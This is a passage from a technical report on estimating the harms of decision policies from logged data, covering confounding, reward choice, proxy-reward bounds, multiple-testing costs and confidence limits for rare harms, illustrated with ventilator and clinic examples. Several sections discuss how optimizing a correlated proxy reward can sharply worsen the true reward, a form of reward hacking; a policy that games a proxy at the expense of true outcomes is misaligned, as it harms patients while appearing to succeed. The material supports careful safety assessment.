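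To decide which values are plausible, Parbhoo and colleagues suggest asking people who know how the data arose, such as clinicians, how much confounding to expect. An analyst can also leave out a recorded factor, such as age, and see how much the odds change. This gives a sense of scale, but an unrecorded factor could have more influence than any recorded one.

With no limit on Γ, the death rate could be anywhere from 7% to 57%. A range that wide is of little use for approving a policy, but it can show that a simulator is bad. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* develops bounds for sequences of decisions that hold under any amount of confounding. It uses them to test "digital twins", computer models meant to predict how a real system, such as a patient's body, will respond. The same test could apply to simulations that a developer offers as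 evidence of safety.

### A state and a model that suit the reward

Value functions and state-action weights need a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next, and what is relevant varies with the reward. A previous failed attempt to remove a breathing tube may help to predict reintubation but not the cost of today's drugs. An analyst can add earlier events to the state and check whether predictions on new records improve. If they improve, the original state was incomplete, but unrecorded factors may still matter even if they don't.

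Even when the state is complete, a model that works for one reward may not work for another. Suppose analysts want to predict the results of three potassium doses, and the logs contain each dose equally often.

| Dose | Average potassium level | Chance of leaving the normal range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 30% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 10% |
| 40 | 4.7 | 30% |

A straight line fits the average levels perfectly, but the best straight line for the chance of leaving the normal range is flat at 23%, so it would underestimate the harm from a policy that always gives the highest dose. An analyst can find this error by comparing predictions with logged outcomes at each dose. The check is harder over many decisions, because the logs contain the rewards that followed the behaviour policy's choices, not the target policy's.

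### A world that stays the same

The final assumption is that patients will respond to the deployed policy as they would have when the logs were made, and that the mix of patients will be similar. Suppose a policy harms 0.5% of low-risk patients and 4% of high-risk patients. If 10% of patients are high-risk, the overall rate is 0.85%, which is under a 1% limit. At a hospital where 25% are high-risk, the rate is about 1.4%, which is over the limit.

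An analyst can correct for a known change in the patient mix by reweighting the groups, as long as the logs contain enough patients in each. A change in how patients respond to treatment is harder to correct for. For example, a new antibiotic might make old mortality estimates obsolete without affecting the estimates for reintubation.

People may also change how they react to the system. In the pretrial study, the tool only makes recommendations, and the outcome depends on what the judge does with them. If judges come to trust the tool more, or learn to ignore it, the same recommendation can lead to different outcomes.

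Analysts can look for past changes by making an estimate from earlier years' data and comparing it with data from later years. This won't reveal changes that deployment causes, so someone has to keep measuring harm once the policy is in use.

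## Which reward functions can a dataset support?

The same records can give a precise score under one reward function and an almost meaningless one under another. Prasad and colleagues (2019) developed a test for this. It is for designers choosing a reward to train on, so an assessor with a fixed policy has to adapt it.

### Admissible rewards

The test covers rewards that are weighted sums of features. For each set of weights w, Prasad and colleagues train a policy and use per-decision importance sampling to estimate its feature expectations μ. The policy's value is then w · μ. They call the weights *admissible* if they meet two conditions.

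The weights are *consistent* if the trained policy scores about as well as the clinicians do under the same weights:

w · μ_b / (1 + ε) ≤ w · μ ≤ w · μ_b / (1 − ε)

Here μ_b is the clinicians' feature expectations and ε is the tolerance. Prasad and colleagues reason that if a reward leads to behaviour very unlike the experts', the designer has probably left something out of it.

The weights are *evaluable* if the lower confidence bound on the policy's value is close enough to the estimate:

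lower bound ≥ (1 − Δ) · w · μ

They state the condition this way in words, but their displayed formula reverses the inequality. The lower bound is the average estimate minus a margin that grows with the spread between patients and shrinks as the number of patients rises. To apply the bound to any weights, they calculate a lower and an upper limit for each feature, then use the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative.

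The test has four steps:

1. Train a policy for the proposed weights.
2. Estimate its feature expectations and their limits from the logs.
3. Reject the weights if either condition fails.
4. After a rejection, record the failed condition as a linear inequality, which rules out the proposed weights and others like them.

A second procedure looks for the admissible weights closest to a designer's proposal. It repeatedly adds small random changes, trains a new policy, and finds the nearest weights that satisfy the inequalities, then averages the results. In a simulated HIV treatment task, the procedure changed a designer's weights on viral count and white blood cells from −0.33 and 0.33 to −0.11 and 0.57. The weights used to generate the data were −0.1 and 0.5.

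The search is designed to move towards the reward behind the data. In another simulation, an agent had to reach the top-right corner of a map, and the logs came from a slightly biased version of a policy trained to do so. Half of the candidate weights passed a very loose consistency threshold (ε of 17 or more), but only the original reward passed at ε = 1. A strict enough evaluability threshold also left only the original reward. This may reassure a designer who trusts the experts, but an assessor usually wants to apply a reward that nobody was pursuing when the data were collected.

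### The ventilator study

Prasad and colleagues applied the method to 6,883 intensive-care admissions, using 3,000 to train policies and 3,883 to test them. They set both ε and Δ to 0.9, which is lenient. A policy's score could be anywhere from about half to ten times the clinicians' score, and the lower bound only had to be at least a tenth of the estimate.

The table lists the admissible weights for ventilation longer than 48 hours, reintubation, and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, in that order. The effective sample sizes come from stretches of about 20 hours in the test admissions.

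| What the designer penalizes | Nearest admissible weights | Effective sample size with the designer's reward | Effective sample size with the admissible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Reintubation only | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 | 113.1 | 119.1 |
| All three equally | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 | 79.9 | 95.6 |

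A reward based on ventilation time alone produced a policy so unlike the clinicians' that thousands of admissions gave an effective sample size of about two patients. Adding small penalties for the other harms raised it to only 13. With 13 patients, an estimated reintubation rate of 10% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points.

The policy changes along with the reward in every row. Effective sample size depends on the behavior policy and the evaluated policy, not on the reward, so the improvement from 2.0 to 13.3 comes entirely from replacing one evaluated policy with another. The first policy is still as hard to evaluate, so if a developer submits it for approval, the assessor can't strengthen the evidence by choosing different reward weights.

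Admissible weights can still be bad ones. In the third row, the weight on the reintubation penalty is slightly negative, so the policy gets a small reward for causing reintubations. Most of the admissible weights heavily penalise abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which favours keeping patients on it. Prasad and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a bias in the clinicians' behaviour.

Both conditions also compare ratios, which only makes sense for positive values. An assessor could restate harm as the share of safe hours, but this can make weak evidence look strong. If the estimated share is 0.90 and the lower limit is 0.80, the limit is 89% of the estimate. The equivalent estimate for the share of unsafe hours is 0.10, with an upper limit of 0.20, which is twice the estimate.

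### The same test for a fixed policy

An assessor can drop the training step and keep the limits on each feature. Suppose the estimated shares of patient-hours under the new ventilator policy are 0.50 ± 0.02 off the ventilator, 0.10 ± 0.06 off it when the patient is not ready to be, and 0.10 ± 0.03 on it when the patient is ready to come off.

Under the developer's reward, which counts only hours off the machine, the new policy scores between 0.48 and 0.52, so the data show that it does far better than the clinicians, who score 0.20. Under the assessor's earlier weights of −5 for dangerous hours and −1 for needless ones, its estimated score is −0.60, with a margin of 5 × 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.33, so the score could be anywhere from −0.93 to −0.27. The clinicians' score of −0.40 falls within that range, so the data don't show whether the new policy is worse than the clinicians by the assessor's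 measure.

If all three feature limits hold at once, the resulting ranges are valid for every weighting of the features. An assessor can therefore try any number of weights without further statistical correction. The only correction needed is the one that makes the limits hold together.

### The cost of asking about many rewards

A 95% confidence interval may miss the true value 5% of the time. With a separate interval for each of 100 rewards, at least one miss is likely unless the errors are strongly related. The usual remedy is a *union bound*. The chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual chances, so an analyst who wants to limit that chance to δ across K rewards gives each interval a miss probability of δ/K.

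*Hoeffding's inequality* shows how much wider the intervals become. If n independent records each contribute a number between 0 and B, then all K averages are within

B · √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the cost grows slowly:

| Number of rewards | Width of each interval, compared with one reward | Records needed to keep the original width |
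|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 times as many |
| 10 | 1.27 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.87 | 3.5 |

Changing the policy can cost far more. With 1,000 records from the policy itself and rewards between 0 and 1, the margin is ±0.043 for one reward and ±0.064 for 100. In the earlier two-treatment clinic, importance weights go up to 9, so B is 9 and the margins become ±0.39 and ±0.58. (Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible value, so these margins are wider than ones based on the standard error.)

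K has to include every reward that somebody might have reported. If a developer computes 100 harm measures and submits the five most favourable, the intervals must allow for all 100. The same applies when an assessor looks at the estimates before deciding which harm to focus on.

An assessor might instead want a guarantee for every reward between 0 and 1, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. If μ is the policy's true occupancy measure and μ̂ the estimate, the largest possible error in its value is

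½ · Σ | μ(s, a) − μ̂(s, a) |

This is the *total variation distance* between the two. The error is largest for the reward that is 1 wherever μ̂ is too high and 0 elsewhere.

In the earlier example of a hidden error, an analyst estimated the new ventilator policy's dangerous hours at 0.05 instead of 0.10 but still got the developer's score right. The analyst must have estimated safe hours off the machine at 0.45 instead of 0.40, so the total variation distance is 0.05. A reward that counts dangerous hours has an error of 0.05, the largest possible at that distance. A guarantee of "no error above 0.05 for any reward" would be true, but it would still allow an estimate of half the actual harm.

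A guarantee that covers all reward functions needs much more data than one that covers K chosen rewards. With S possible outcomes and n records, the typical error in the estimated outcome distribution scales as √(S/n), while the error for the K rewards scales as √(ln K / n).

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern for training policies. Their method counts how often each action led to each next state, then uses the estimated probabilities to find the best policy for each reward. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of logged episodes needed is

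- H² · log K / (d_m · ε²) to train good policies for K rewards
- H² · S / (d_m · ε²) to train good policies for all rewards

H is the number of steps, S is the number of states, and ε is now the allowed loss in value. The factor d_m is the smallest share of logged steps for any state-action pair in the data. With 24 steps, 10,000 states and two actions, going from one reward to 100 raises the leading term, including logarithmic factors, by a little under 30%, while covering all rewards multiplies it by 10,000.

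These rates assume a finite list of states and logs that reach every state any policy could reach. A patient described by 32 numbers hardly ever returns to the same state, so the formulas show how the amount of data needed grows, but not how many patients are needed. Yin and Wang also show that estimating the value of *every* policy under one known reward increases the data needed by the same extra factor S, at least for methods that estimate transition probabilities. An assessor with one fixed policy and a short list of rewards avoids both factors.

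### When nobody can write the reward down

Some harms are hard to express as a formula over recorded data. For example, clinicians may recognize a bad recovery without being able to define it. The assessor may then know only that some measurable proxy tends to agree with the true reward under current practice.

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a bound for an *r-correlated proxy*, a reward whose correlation with the true reward is r, above zero, over the states and actions of a base policy. The bound can be derived by first rescaling each reward, subtracting its mean under the base policy and dividing by its standard deviation under that policy. The rescaled proxy P and the rescaled true reward T then both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy.

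Now consider the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, D = P − r · T. Under the base policy its average is 0 and its variance is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². Under a new policy its average is G_P − r · G_T, where G_P and G_T are the gains over the base policy in proxy and true reward. That average can move away from 0 only if the new policy's occupancy measure differs from the base policy's, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far:

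G_P − r · G_T ≤ √( (1 − r²) · χ² ), with χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_b)² / μ_b

Rearranging gives a lower limit on the true gain:

G_T ≥ [ G_P − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ] / r

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If χ² is 1.5, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.73) / 0.8 = 0.33 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy. The bound guarantees an improvement only when χ² is below 2.78.

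This χ² is also the variance of the state-action importance weights, so a larger χ² both weakens the guarantee and makes the value estimate noisier. At χ² = 2.78, the effective sample size is about 26% of the logged steps. The bound also requires the new policy to avoid every state-action pair that the base policy never reaches.

Checking that two policies usually choose similar actions isn't enough. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, over several decisions, none of the usual limits on differences in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their blood-glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually took glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A developer who reports 85% agreement with clinicians therefore hasn't shown that χ² is small.

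A negative limit doesn't show that a policy is harmful. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a policy improves both rewards but the limit never rises above zero.

They use the bound to train policies by subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward. In the glucose simulator, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −599.0 thousand, and training with the penalty raised it to −47.6 thousand. However, they chose the size of the penalty using the true reward, which a developer couldn't do if the true reward were unknown.

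### The worst reward in a set

In their 2026 study, Liu and colleagues take the set of all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy and calculate which one is worst for a policy. On the same scale, the worst possible true gain is

r · G_P − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − G_P² )

This is tighter because the known proxy gain already accounts for part of the divergence. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, it gives 0.38 at χ² = 1.5 and −0.24 at χ² = 4. But both formulas reach zero at the same divergence, so the newer one gives a better figure for the size of a gain but doesn't guarantee a gain in any more cases.

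The invented ventilator figures illustrate the two limits. The proxy is hours off the machine. The new policy improves it by 0.75 standard deviations, and χ² is 0.74. Suppose the true reward adds one point for each safe hour off the machine and subtracts either one or five points for each dangerous hour.

| Points lost per dangerous hour | Correlation with the proxy | Limit from Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case from Liu and colleagues | Actual gain |
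|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.19 | −0.49 | −0.27 | −0.22 |

In the second row, the new policy is worse than the clinicians, and neither formula guarantees otherwise. If the true reward counts only dangerous hours, its correlation with the proxy is −0.29. The proxy then does not meet the definition, because all the harm under the clinicians' policy happens during hours that the proxy rewards. This is likely to be common for harm rewards, since a developer's measure of success often increases with the activity that causes the harm.

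Liu and colleagues trained policies to do well in the worst case and compared them with policies trained using Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The table gives worst-case gains, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy.

| Simulator | Assumed correlation | Earlier method | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
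| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 |

Worst-case training greatly reduced the possible losses relative to the reference policy but eliminated none of them, so none of these policies was guaranteed to beat it. The calculation also left out trajectories that reached states and actions the reference policy never visited, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. The extreme figures come from rewards that few people would consider plausible. On the true reward, the newer method did better in the pandemic simulator (a gain of 1.3, against a loss of 1.0) and worse in traffic (12.7 against 16.9).

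To exclude implausible rewards, Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower set, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. Using the proxy's own features, policies trained for this set had worst-case gains of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When the researchers switched to the features of the true reward, such as commuting time in place of speed, the gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17. An assessor who uses a narrow set therefore relies on the list of features being complete.

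The narrow version also identifies which weights are worst for a policy. In traffic, one policy's worst reward put nearly all its weight on headway, the gap between vehicles. An assessor could use this kind of result to decide what to measure next.

### Who could know the correlation?

The guarantee depends heavily on r. For a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 4, the worst case is −0.24 if r is 0.8 and +0.15 if r is 0.9, so a developer who is free to set r can determine whether the policy passes.

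Liu and colleagues tried several values of r in their experiments and kept the one whose trained policy had the best worst-case return. This can tune a training method, but it doesn't reveal the actual correlation. They acknowledge that neither their method nor the earlier one has a principled way to choose r when it is unknown.

They suggest estimating the correlation by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's states and actions. People can sometimes score individual cases even if they can't write down a rule. With 100 scored cases and a sample correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% interval (from Fisher's z-transformation) runs from 0.72 to 0.86. For a proxy gain of 1, the largest divergence that still guarantees an improvement is then 2.1 at the lower end of the interval, which a cautious assessor would use, and 3.9 at the upper end.

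The standard interval assumes independent cases and roughly bell-shaped scores. Hours from the same patient are not independent, and a score for a rare harm is almost always zero, so the real uncertainty would be greater than the interval shows.

An assessor who has these scores may not need the correlation, because weighting each scored case by its importance weight gives a direct estimate of the new policy's true value. Using the correlation instead means reducing the scores to one number and assuming the worst about everything else. The correlation is most useful when the individual scores are unavailable, for example because an earlier study published only the correlation.

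Developers often learn a reward from human ratings, and the model's error then also sets a lower bound on its correlation with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.8. The developer has to measure that error against the true reward, because if the raters overlook a harm, a model can match their ratings closely and still have a low correlation with the true reward.

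### Distances between reward functions

An assessor who has two reward functions as formulas or programs can compare them without evaluating any policy. Simply comparing their values can mislead, because rewards that look very different may rank policies identically. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, as does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each move from state s to s′, for any bounded function Φ. If Φ is 1 off the ventilator and 0 on it, the policy receives a bonus when the tube comes out and a penalty when it goes back in. Over a whole stay, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state and is the same for every policy.

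The EPIC distance, which Gleave and co-workers proposed in 2020, measures how much two reward functions differ. It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes shaping, then calculates √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the converted rewards. A correlation of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.32. The conversion requires reward values for impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward can give arbitrary values for those moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* proposes another distance, DARD, which uses a model of the environment to stay close to moves that can happen.

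*STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances with a stronger link to policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to calculate one. The analyst puts both rewards in a standard form, divides each by its overall size, measures the distance between them and halves it, so the result lies between 0 and 1. A distance of zero means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

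These distances limit *regret*, which here means the true reward lost by switching from one policy to another that scores higher under the second reward. A small distance guarantees that the worst possible regret is small relative to the range of possible values. Skalse and Abate explain that a lower limit also matters, because without one, two rewards could be far apart even though optimizing one never does much damage under the other. With both limits, a large distance means that some change of policy would be an improvement under one reward and cause a substantial loss under the other.

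An assessor with ten candidate harm measures could use the distances to group those that rank policies almost identically, then evaluate only one from each group. This works for comparing policies but not for checking a fixed limit. If one injury score is exactly twice another, their distance is zero, but a policy could meet a 1% limit on the smaller score and break it on the larger one. A large distance isn't evidence against a particular policy, because the loss may come from switching between policies that nobody proposes to use.

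## How much can logs say about rare or severe harms?

Rare harms are much harder to estimate from logs than common outcomes. In the earlier two-treatment clinic, the new policy would give B to 90% of patients instead of 10%, so each logged patient on B counts nine times. Suppose A seriously harms 0.1% of patients and B seriously harms 1%.

The new policy's harm rate is 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 1% = 0.91%, nearly five times the clinic's 0.19%. In a log of 1,000 patients, about 100 received B, and B harmed one of them on average. Each patient harmed by B adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate, so the estimate is close to 0, 0.9% or 1.8% depending on whether the log contains none, one or two such patients. Its standard error is 0.90 percentage points, about as large as the harm rate itself.

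In 37% of data sets of this size, B harms nobody. The estimate then comes entirely from harms under A, each weighted by one ninth. If A harmed one patient, the clinic's own harm rate is 0.1% and the estimate for the new policy is a ninth of that, about 0.01%, even though the new policy is more dangerous.

| What the analyst estimates | Patients needed for a standard error of 10% of the true value |
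|---|---|
| Success rate, from the clinic's logs | 1,100 |
| Harm rate, from the clinic's logs | 98,000 |
| Harm rate, by treating patients under the new policy | 11,000 |

The trial in the last row would seriously harm about 100 people.

The effective sample size is still 123, so it does not reflect any of this. An assessor learns more from the number of harmed patients in the logs and the weight of each one.

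Better estimators don't help much either. Self-normalising made the estimate of the success rate much more precise, but it leaves the standard error of the harm rate at 0.90 percentage points, and so does a doubly robust estimator with a perfect model. Nearly all the noise comes from whether B happened to harm anyone, which neither method can change.

### Upper limits on harm

A regulator will usually want a 95% upper limit on harm as well as an estimate.

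The usual shortcut adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, which assumes the estimate follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for many rewards at once, doesn't need that assumption. For a single upper limit, it adds b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) to the average, where b is the largest value a weighted reward can take and δ is the allowed chance that the true value is above the limit.

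The *empirical Bernstein inequality* also uses V, the variance of the weighted rewards in the data:

upper limit = average + √( 2V · ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

This divides b by n instead of √n, so a large b widens the bound less. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives both inequalities as lower limits, and *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses the Bernstein version for both upper and lower limits. The table applies them to 1,000 of the clinic's records, where b is 9 and the true harm rate is 0.91%. A harms one patient in both columns.

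| Method | 95% upper limit if B harms one patient | 95% upper limit if B harms nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 11.1% | 7.8% |
| Hoeffding | 35.7% | 34.8% |

The normal approximation gives the limits that look most useful, but they miss the true rate in 37% of data sets instead of 5%. When B harms nobody in the data, both the estimate and its standard error are too low, because the analyst calculates them from the same records. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) makes a similar objection to Student's t intervals, because the analyst must also estimate the variance by importance sampling.

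*Bootstrapping* has the same weakness. An analyst draws new data sets at random from the logged records, repeats the estimate on each, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. If the logs contain no harms under B, none of the new data sets will contain any. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), bootstrap limits can need about a tenth of the data that guaranteed limits need, but they are only approximate.

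The two guaranteed limits are valid but loose. To show that the new policy harms fewer than 2% of patients, an analyst would typically need about 16,000 records with the Bernstein limit and a million with Hoeffding's. In a case this simple, the analyst can get a tighter limit by bounding each treatment's harm rate separately. If B harmed none of 100 patients, an exact calculation limits its harm rate to 3.0%, so B contributes at most 2.7 percentage points to the new policy's rate. This method stops working when patients differ in many ways or receive many treatments in a row.

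### When one record could have an enormous weight

Over a series of decisions, b becomes the largest possible product of weights. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated runs of a standard test problem, in which a weak car has to climb a hill in 20 steps. They scaled the return to lie between 0 and 1. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 2.5 billion. The estimated value was 0.191, and the 95% lower limits were:

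| Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the largest value seen) | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

Thomas and colleagues cap every weighted return at a threshold and apply the Bernstein inequality to the capped values. They choose the threshold using a twentieth of the data and use the rest to calculate a lower limit on the capped average. Capping can only lower the average, so this is also a lower limit on the true value.

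An assessor of harm needs an upper limit, but capping the weighted harms lowers the estimate and makes the policy look safer. The estimate is also too low on average when the logs lack some of the new policy's actions. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower limit still holds in that case. Such an underestimate is cautious when the reward is a benefit, but dangerous when it is a count of injuries.

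An assessor can avoid both problems by scoring safe outcomes instead, finding a lower limit on the safe share and subtracting it from 100%. However, this makes the plain importance-sampling estimate noisier. In the clinic, its standard error is 8.4 percentage points for the safe share, compared with 0.90 for the harm rate, because every safe patient under B now counts nine times. Self-normalised estimates of safety and harm always add up to 100%, so switching between them adds no noise. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) builds a lower limit around such estimates for single decisions, and reports that it was tighter than its main competitors on synthetic and real data.

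Thomas and colleagues also tested their method on a rare but desirable event, clicks on advertisements. They used data from a large company's website to simulate visitors who each saw 20 advertisements. Visitors clicked on about 0.38% of advertisements under the existing policy and about 0.43% under the new one. The method needed 2 million simulated visitors to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was an improvement. Unlike a busy website, an intensive-care unit can't collect that many records in a few weeks.

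Even this method weakens as the number of decisions grows. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) notes that bounds based on concentration inequalities or bootstrapping become uninformative over long horizons. It proposes weighting states instead of whole trajectories, and searching for the worst value among all environments close to the one in the data. Its method assumes that the old policy sometimes takes every action in every state.

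A limit can also be used to decide whether a policy passes. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) describes an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum performance and a δ, and returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. A regulator using this test with δ at 5% who received 100 unsafe policies could expect to pass up to five of them.

### The whole distribution of outcomes

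The distributional successor measure recovers the spread of outcomes by learning a model, but importance weights can do it without one.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the probability that the total reward G is at or below any level x:

F̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ ρᵢ · 1(Gᵢ ≤ x)

Here ρᵢ is the weight of trajectory i, and 1(Gᵢ ≤ x) is 1 if that trajectory's total is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each x this is ordinary importance sampling with a yes-or-no reward. The limits take three steps:

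1. Choose several levels of x and calculate a confidence interval for F at each, dividing the allowed chance of a miss among them.
2. Fill in the gaps, using the fact that F never falls as x rises. This gives a band that contains the whole true curve with the stated probability.
3. For any quantity of interest, such as the median or the average of the worst 5%, find the smallest and largest values that a curve inside the band could have.

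All the resulting limits hold together, so an assessor can examine several without another correction.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, including one on type-1 diabetes. In the diabetes task, each trajectory covered one day, and the old policy chose at random half the time and otherwise followed the new one. They repeated the tests 30 times and estimated the full curves from about 95,000 trajectories. The estimates closely matched the true mean, variance, median and tail average. The limits on the variance and the tail average needed more data to narrow than those on the median. The method requires the old policy's recorded action probabilities and good coverage. Even then, the noise in its estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

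For single decisions, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, give an explicit limit on the error in the curve. With probability 1 − δ, it is nowhere larger than

4 · w_max · ln(4/δ) / n + 2 · √( 2 · w₂ · ln(4/δ) / n )

where w_max is the largest weight and w₂ is the average squared weight. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the average has at most this error, and the average of the worst share α has at most 1/α times as much. With 1,000 of the clinic's records and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.69, which is nearly useless. To guarantee the average of the worst 5% to within 0.1, the clinic would need about 11 million records.

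In practice the errors can be much smaller than the guarantee. Huang and colleagues turned two classification data sets into decision problems, with an old policy that chose at random 90% of the time. On PageBlocks, a doubly robust version matched the accuracy of importance sampling with about a tenth of the data. On OptDigits, its model was poor at first, and it did worse than importance sampling until the data set grew. Their guarantee requires coverage, a known old policy and an upper limit on the weights. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves bounds that hold without that limit, but still only for single decisions.

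These tail measures don't make a rare yes-or-no harm easier to estimate. If 0.91% of patients suffer harm, the average harm among the worst-off 5% is 0.91 / 5 = 0.18, which is just the harm rate divided by a constant. The median outcome is "no harm" under both of the clinic's policies, so it can't distinguish them. Tail averages become useful when injuries differ in severity.

### An interval for one patient

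A limit on the average harm doesn't say how bad things could get for a particular patient. *Conformal prediction* gives a range that should contain one new outcome with a chosen probability. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted it to a change of policy over several decisions. One version works like this:

1. Use half of the logs to estimate how much more or less likely each total reward would be under the new policy.
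2. Weight the totals in the other half accordingly, leaving some weight for the outcome that has not happened yet.
3. For a 90% interval, take the range between the 5th and 95th weighted percentiles.

One test of the approach used a simulated warehouse that reorders stock for 20 or 40 days. The old policy chose at random 40% of the time, and the new ones did so between 15% and 65% of the time. The target was for 90% of outcomes to fall inside their intervals. With 40 days, a bootstrap method reached this target only when the old and new policies were nearly the same. The conformal methods came closer to it, and the new versions gave shorter intervals than an earlier one.

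The guarantee holds only if the old policy could produce every outcome that the new one could. It also weakens when the estimated weights are inaccurate. An average error of 0.10 in the weights lowers Foffano and colleagues' guarantee from 90% to 85%.

Because the interval depends on the patient's starting state, it can be wider for a frail patient than for a healthy one. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* points out that the intervals from the two distributional methods don't adapt to the patient. But the conformal guarantee applies only on average across patients. If one patient in ten is frail, a 90% guarantee could hold even if the interval were wrong for every frail patient.

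An assessor can also learn little about rare harms from a 90% interval. Under the new policy, 99.09% of the clinic's patients would escape harm, so an interval containing only "no harm" would be correct. The interval would have to include harm only if its level were above 99.09%.

### Collecting data where harm is more likely

Some of these difficulties come from relying on data collected under the old policy, but rare failures are also hard to measure by direct testing. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so testers would need roughly 280,000 ordinary runs to see 100 failures. If they can choose the starting conditions, they can test difficult ones more often and correct for the oversampling with importance weights.

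*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. The method alters a copy of the model so that it produces the event more often, then weights the copy's outputs to estimate the original model's probability of producing it. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 outputs per estimate gave a typical 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That margin is wide, but an ordinary sample of that size would usually contain no such event. Analysts can't use this method on fixed logs, because they can't make the old policy take more risks after the data is collected.

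An assessor may be able to add a few new trials to the logs. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) presents a method for choosing trials that cover what the new policy would do but the logs don't show. It reports that this method gives more accurate estimates than other designs in two simulated tasks and a driving study based on real road logs. The method prioritizes situations that the new policy reaches often, whether or not they are dangerous, so a rare but deadly situation may get few trials.

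Giving B to another 900 patients would reduce the standard error of the clinic's harm estimate from 0.90 to 0.28 percentage points, but would seriously harm about nine of them. Simulated trials can improve the estimate without harming patients if the simulator reproduces the harm correctly.

### Near misses

An assessor can instead count a more common event that often comes before the harm. In the clinic this might be a sudden drop in blood pressure, which staff can usually reverse. Suppose these figures hold:

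| Treatment | Patients with a near miss | Near misses that become serious harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The new policy would cause near misses in 18.2% of patients. With 1,000 records, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points, or 22% of the true value, compared with 99% for the harm rate. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take about 4,800 records for near misses, compared with 98,000 for the harm rate.

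To estimate serious harms from near misses, the analyst also needs to know what share of near misses become serious, which is 5% here. The same 1,000 records contain only about 38 near misses and two serious harms, so they give a very poor estimate of that share. A harm estimate that relied on it would have a standard error of about 74% of the true value. The large gain in precision comes only if the 5% is already well known, perhaps from national records.

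The share of near misses that end in serious harm must also be the same for both treatments. Suppose B causes near misses in only 1% of patients, but all of them end in serious harm. The new policy would then reduce near misses from 1.9% to 1.1% of patients but cause almost five times as much serious harm. To check for this, an analyst needs records of serious harms under both treatments, which the logs lack.

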